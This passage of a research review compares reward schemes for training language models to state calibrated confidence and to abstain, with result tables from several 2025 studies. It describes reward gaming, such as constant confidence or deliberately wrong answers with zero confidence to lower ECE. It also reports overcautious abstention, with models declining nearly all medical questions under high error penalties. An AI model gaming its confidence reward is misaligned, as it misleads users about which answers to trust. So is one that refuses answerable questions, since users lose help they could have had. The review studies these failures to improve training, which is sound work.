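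On ordinary questions, however, the log-loss version did not collapse, and its accuracy was only 2.6 percentage points lower than the Brier version's. A model trained on a reward with a loophole may not learn to exploit it.

### Adding the Brier score to correctness

For their main experiment, Damani and colleagues used 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require a model to combine facts from two passages. They removed one or both of the needed passages from two thirds of the questions, so that the model often lacked the information to answer. The model wrote its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of its doubts and a confidence level.

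The table gives results on new HotpotQA questions with both passages present. The last column is the Brier score a model would get if it always stated its overall accuracy as its confidence.

| Model and reward | Accuracy (%) | AUROC | ECE | Brier | Brier with constant confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, correctness only | 63.0 | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.23 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, correctness and Brier | 62.1 | 0.69 | 0.03 | 0.21 | 0.24 |
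| Qwen2.5-7B, correctness first, then Brier on the confidence only | 62.0 | 0.53 | 0.08 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| OLMo 2 7B, correctness and Brier | 61.3 | 0.58 | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Qwen3-8B, correctness and Brier | 61.8 | 0.58 | 0.23 | 0.28 | 0.24 |

For Qwen2.5-7B, the combined reward almost eliminated the calibration error with little loss of accuracy. The reward includes the Brier score, which depends on both calibration and discrimination, so gains in ECE and AUROC are only weak evidence of a wider effect, even though neither measure is in the reward.

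The third and fourth rows show a less obvious failure. These models have a low ECE, but their Brier scores are no better than they would get by stating about 62% every time. Their confidence varies between answers, but it is of very little use for deciding which ones to check. Anyone who looked only at ECE would conclude that the training had worked.

The researchers also tested Qwen2.5-7B on six kinds of questions it had not trained on, including obscure facts, common sense, graduate-level science and mathematics. Compared with the model trained only for correctness, average ECE fell from 0.46 to 0.21, AUROC rose from 0.50 to 0.68, and accuracy was slightly higher. But on CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday reasoning questions, ECE rose from 0.09 to 0.30. Both models answered about 91% of these questions correctly, so the model trained only for correctness looked well calibrated because it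 was always confident. The other model was far too cautious, though its confidence separated right answers from wrong ones much better (an AUROC of 0.73 against 0.50).

Consistency between a model's confidences is less directly tied to the reward. If only one answer to a question can be right, the confidences a model gives to different answers should add up to no more than 100%. Training with the combined reward brought these totals close to 100% on HotpotQA. On new kinds of questions, the totals were often above 100%, but closer to it than those of the model trained only for correctness.

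The model's written analysis of its doubts improved less reliably. In a separate run on 15,000 mathematics problems, Damani and colleagues found that the analyses stayed generic and often did not refer to particular steps. In one problem, the model had to work out how many different films five friends watched. It failed to subtract some of the films that smaller groups had watched together, and answered 71 instead of 63. Its analysis focused on the meaning of a phrase in the problem and missed the mistake. The stated confidence of 60% was a useful warning, but a user who followed the explanation would have checked the wrong thing.

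To get better analyses, the researchers first trained the model on 500 examples written by a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1. AUROC on mathematics rose from 0.67 to 0.78, but accuracy on other subjects fell from 50.9% to 43.8%. The model often worked out the right answer and then put an unrelated number in the answer field. Adding a line to the prompt telling it not to do this brought accuracy back to 49.8%, so most of the drop came from this error rather than from lost knowledge.

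### Rewarding only the stated confidence

Another way to stop a model from being wrong on purpose is to reward only its stated confidence, not its answers. In *Rewarding Doubt*, Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues (2025) had the model answer first and then state its confidence on a scale from 0 to 10, which they rewarded using log loss with the sign reversed. The model can't raise this reward by changing its answer, so log loss doesn't encourage deliberate errors here.

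They trained Llama 3 8B on TriviaQA and then tested it on two sets of multiple-choice questions without further training.

| Test | ECE before | ECE after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.35 | 0.02 | 0.59 | 0.86 |
| MedQA (medicine) | 0.45 | 0.11 | 0.51 | 0.66 |
| CommonsenseQA | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.54 | 0.64 |

Accuracy on TriviaQA stayed at 63%. Discrimination improved on both new tests, but calibration improved on only one. The other experiment had a similar result on CommonsenseQA, despite using different models, rewards and training questions. A model's ability to tell which answers are doubtful seems to transfer to new questions more reliably than its overall level of confidence, since the right level depends on how hard the questions are.

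The training also improved calibration on questions with several right answers, where a model must give a confidence for each. ECE fell from 0.53 to 0.18 for a model trained only on single answers, and to about 0.1 for one trained on lists. Bani-Harouni and colleagues did not measure abstention or hedging words. A model that gives a confidence of "3 out of 10" when asked might still word the same answer firmly in conversation.

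### A different model for each penalty

Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, trained abstention directly with a method called Reinforced Hesitation. The reward is the error-penalty score, which subtracts *L* for a wrong answer. They trained a separate copy of a model for each value of *L*, so each copy had a fixed threshold to learn.

On competition mathematics, they compared copies of Qwen3.5-4B with one trained on correctness and the Brier score, as in Damani and colleagues' experiment. A separate program withheld that copy's answers whenever its stated confidence was below the threshold for the penalty. Each cell gives the percentages of right answers, wrong answers and abstentions.

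| Penalty *L* | Trained on that penalty | Trained on confidence, with a threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.5, 11.4, 0.1 | 88.7, 11.3, 0.0 |
| 1 | 87.6, 6.3, 6.1 | 87.3, 7.4, 5.3 |
| 2 | 85.8, 6.1, 8.2 | 80.9, 5.8, 13.2 |
| 5 | 81.8, 5.2, 13.0 | 80.9, 5.8, 13.3 |
| 10 | 62.9, 2.8, 34.4 | 42.7, 2.6, 54.7 |

In theory, well-calibrated confidence is enough to abstain well at every penalty, and at low penalties it nearly was. At a penalty of 10, the program withheld many right answers whose stated confidence was just below the threshold. The copy trained on that penalty gave 20 more right answers per 100 questions with almost the same number of errors. When the penalty is high, a small calibration error near the threshold does a lot of harm. The comparison may favour Reinforced Hesitation somewhat, because the researchers chose each copy's best training stage by its score on the problems used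 in the comparison.

Damani and colleagues tested the reverse, whether training on abstention makes a model's stated confidence more accurate. They rewarded a model with 1 point for a right answer, 0.5 for an abstention and 0 for an error, then told it never to abstain and asked for its confidence. Its ECE on HotpotQA was 0.31, slightly better than the 0.37 for the model trained only for correctness but much worse than the 0.03 for the model trained with the Brier score. A model trained on abstention only has to learn whether its chance of being right is above or below 50%, so this training doesn't teach it to tell 60% from 90%.

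Abstention did carry over to a new kind of question. Mohamadi and colleagues trained a smaller model on short medical questions and tested it on long descriptions of patients. With a penalty of 5 for errors, 86% of its answers were right, compared with 52.5% when errors had no penalty, but it answered fewer than 6% of the questions. With a penalty of 10, it declined more than 99% of them, which made it useless in practice. Declining was still a sensible response to the reward, because answering scores better than declining only when the answer is more than 91% likely to be right, and none of the medical models was right that often.

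The same collapse happened on logic puzzles with a penalty of 20. With a penalty of 10, the model declined 97% of the easy puzzles partway through training but only 10% by the end, so a developer who stopped early would have got a model that declined far more often. Even the finished model always declined some puzzles that the unpenalised model solved in more than 85% of attempts.

The penalised copies tended to abstain on harder problems. On the mathematics problems that the copy with a penalty of 1 usually declined, the unpenalised copy was right only 34% of the time, compared with 88.5% overall. On those that the copy with a penalty of 10 usually declined, the unpenalised copy was right 75% of the time, so the penalised copy withheld about three right answers for every error it avoided. Someone who can easily check answers would find that excessive, but it made sense under a penalty of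 10.

The models' stated reasons were less informative. Mohamadi and colleagues read 44 abstentions on logic puzzles and found that 59% cited time or effort, with phrases such as "this is taking too long". The reasons were similar whether or not a copy of the model with a lower penalty could often solve the puzzle. A user therefore couldn't tell from the explanation whether it was worth asking again.

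No copy was best at every penalty. On mathematics, the unpenalised copy scored 0.89 with no penalty for errors and −0.20 with a penalty of 10, while the copy trained with a penalty of 10 scored 0.64 and 0.39. The researchers then trained one model on a mix of penalties, stating the current penalty in each prompt. Its abstention rate rose by only 8 percentage points from the lowest penalty to the highest, compared with 34 across the separate copies, and it behaved much like a model trained on the average penalty. Training on open rubrics therefore doesn't guarantee that a model will follow them.

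The separate copies can be used in sequence, with the most cautious answering first. Any question a copy declines goes to the next one. Four copies used this way give about as many right answers as the unpenalised copy alone, with 6.9% wrong instead of 11.4%, and take 1.5 attempts per question on average. A developer who kept only the copy with the best single score could not do this.

### Learning the model's own doubt first

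EliCal, the method Ni and colleagues used to reduce the need for marked answers, has two training targets. The longer version of their paper, *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (2025), shows how the two differ. It also describes HonestyBench, a collection of ten sets of factual questions. Five sets provide about 560,000 training questions, and the other five test whether the results hold for question sets not used in training.

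EliCal adds a small component that uses a model's internal state after the question to predict a confidence before the model answers. Training first targets agreement among 20 sampled answers, then accuracy. Both stages minimise the squared difference between prediction and target.

The table gives AUROC for Qwen2.5-7B.

| Method | Five familiar datasets | Five new datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement between samples, no training | 0.74 | 0.70 |
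| First stage only | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Second stage only, 1,000 marked questions | 0.73 | 0.77 |
| Both stages, 1,000 marked questions | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Both stages, all questions marked | 0.86 | 0.86 |

Training the model first to estimate its own uncertainty gave it a much better start on predicting its errors. Models trained in both stages also did clearly better on MMLU, whose multiple-choice format is unlike anything in the training data, than a model trained only on correctness, even when the latter was trained on all 560,000 graded questions.

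But the two targets can conflict. On 2WikiMultihopQA, one of the familiar datasets, agreement between samples had an AUROC of only 0.55, barely better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. After both stages with 1,000 marked questions, the trained confidence had an AUROC of 0.82. To improve that much, it must have moved far from the agreement between samples. It therefore predicted correctness better but, by the definition of Yona and colleagues, was probably less faithful to the model's uncertainty.

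The experiment also leaves the wording of the replies unchanged, so they may sound as firm as before. The confidence estimate comes from the added component, and a program could use it to decide when to search the web or withhold an answer.

### A target needs more protection than a report

These results support part of the case for deriving a score from the penalty assigned to errors. A proper score with enough weight on correctness can train useful numerical confidence, and some of the improvement carries over to new subjects. The evidence that one number measures honest uncertainty as a whole is much weaker. Training on confidence gave good abstention only when that penalty was low, training on abstention barely improved confidence, and neither reliably produced informative explanations of doubt. Improvements might carry over more in larger models, but the largest model tested has 32 billion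 parameters.

The experiments also show why a score that is acceptable in a report can be a bad training target. ECE is reasonable to report for models that are all trying to answer, but a model trained to lower it can give the same confidence every time, or give deliberately wrong answers with zero confidence. Some composites would also be bad targets. The Epistemic Honesty Quotient, for example, gives more credit for a hedge than for a firm right answer. That may do little harm on a test made mostly of questions nobody should answer, but as a reward it would teach a model to hedge on facts it knows.

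Training on a score makes it weaker evidence about the model. The model with zero accuracy would come first on any ranking by ECE or Brier score, and only its accuracy reveals the problem. Testers can guard against this by keeping some measures, and some kinds of questions, out of training. For a model trained on correctness and the Brier score, the most useful measures to keep out would be its errors and abstentions at high penalties, and whether the wording of its replies matches the confidence it states.
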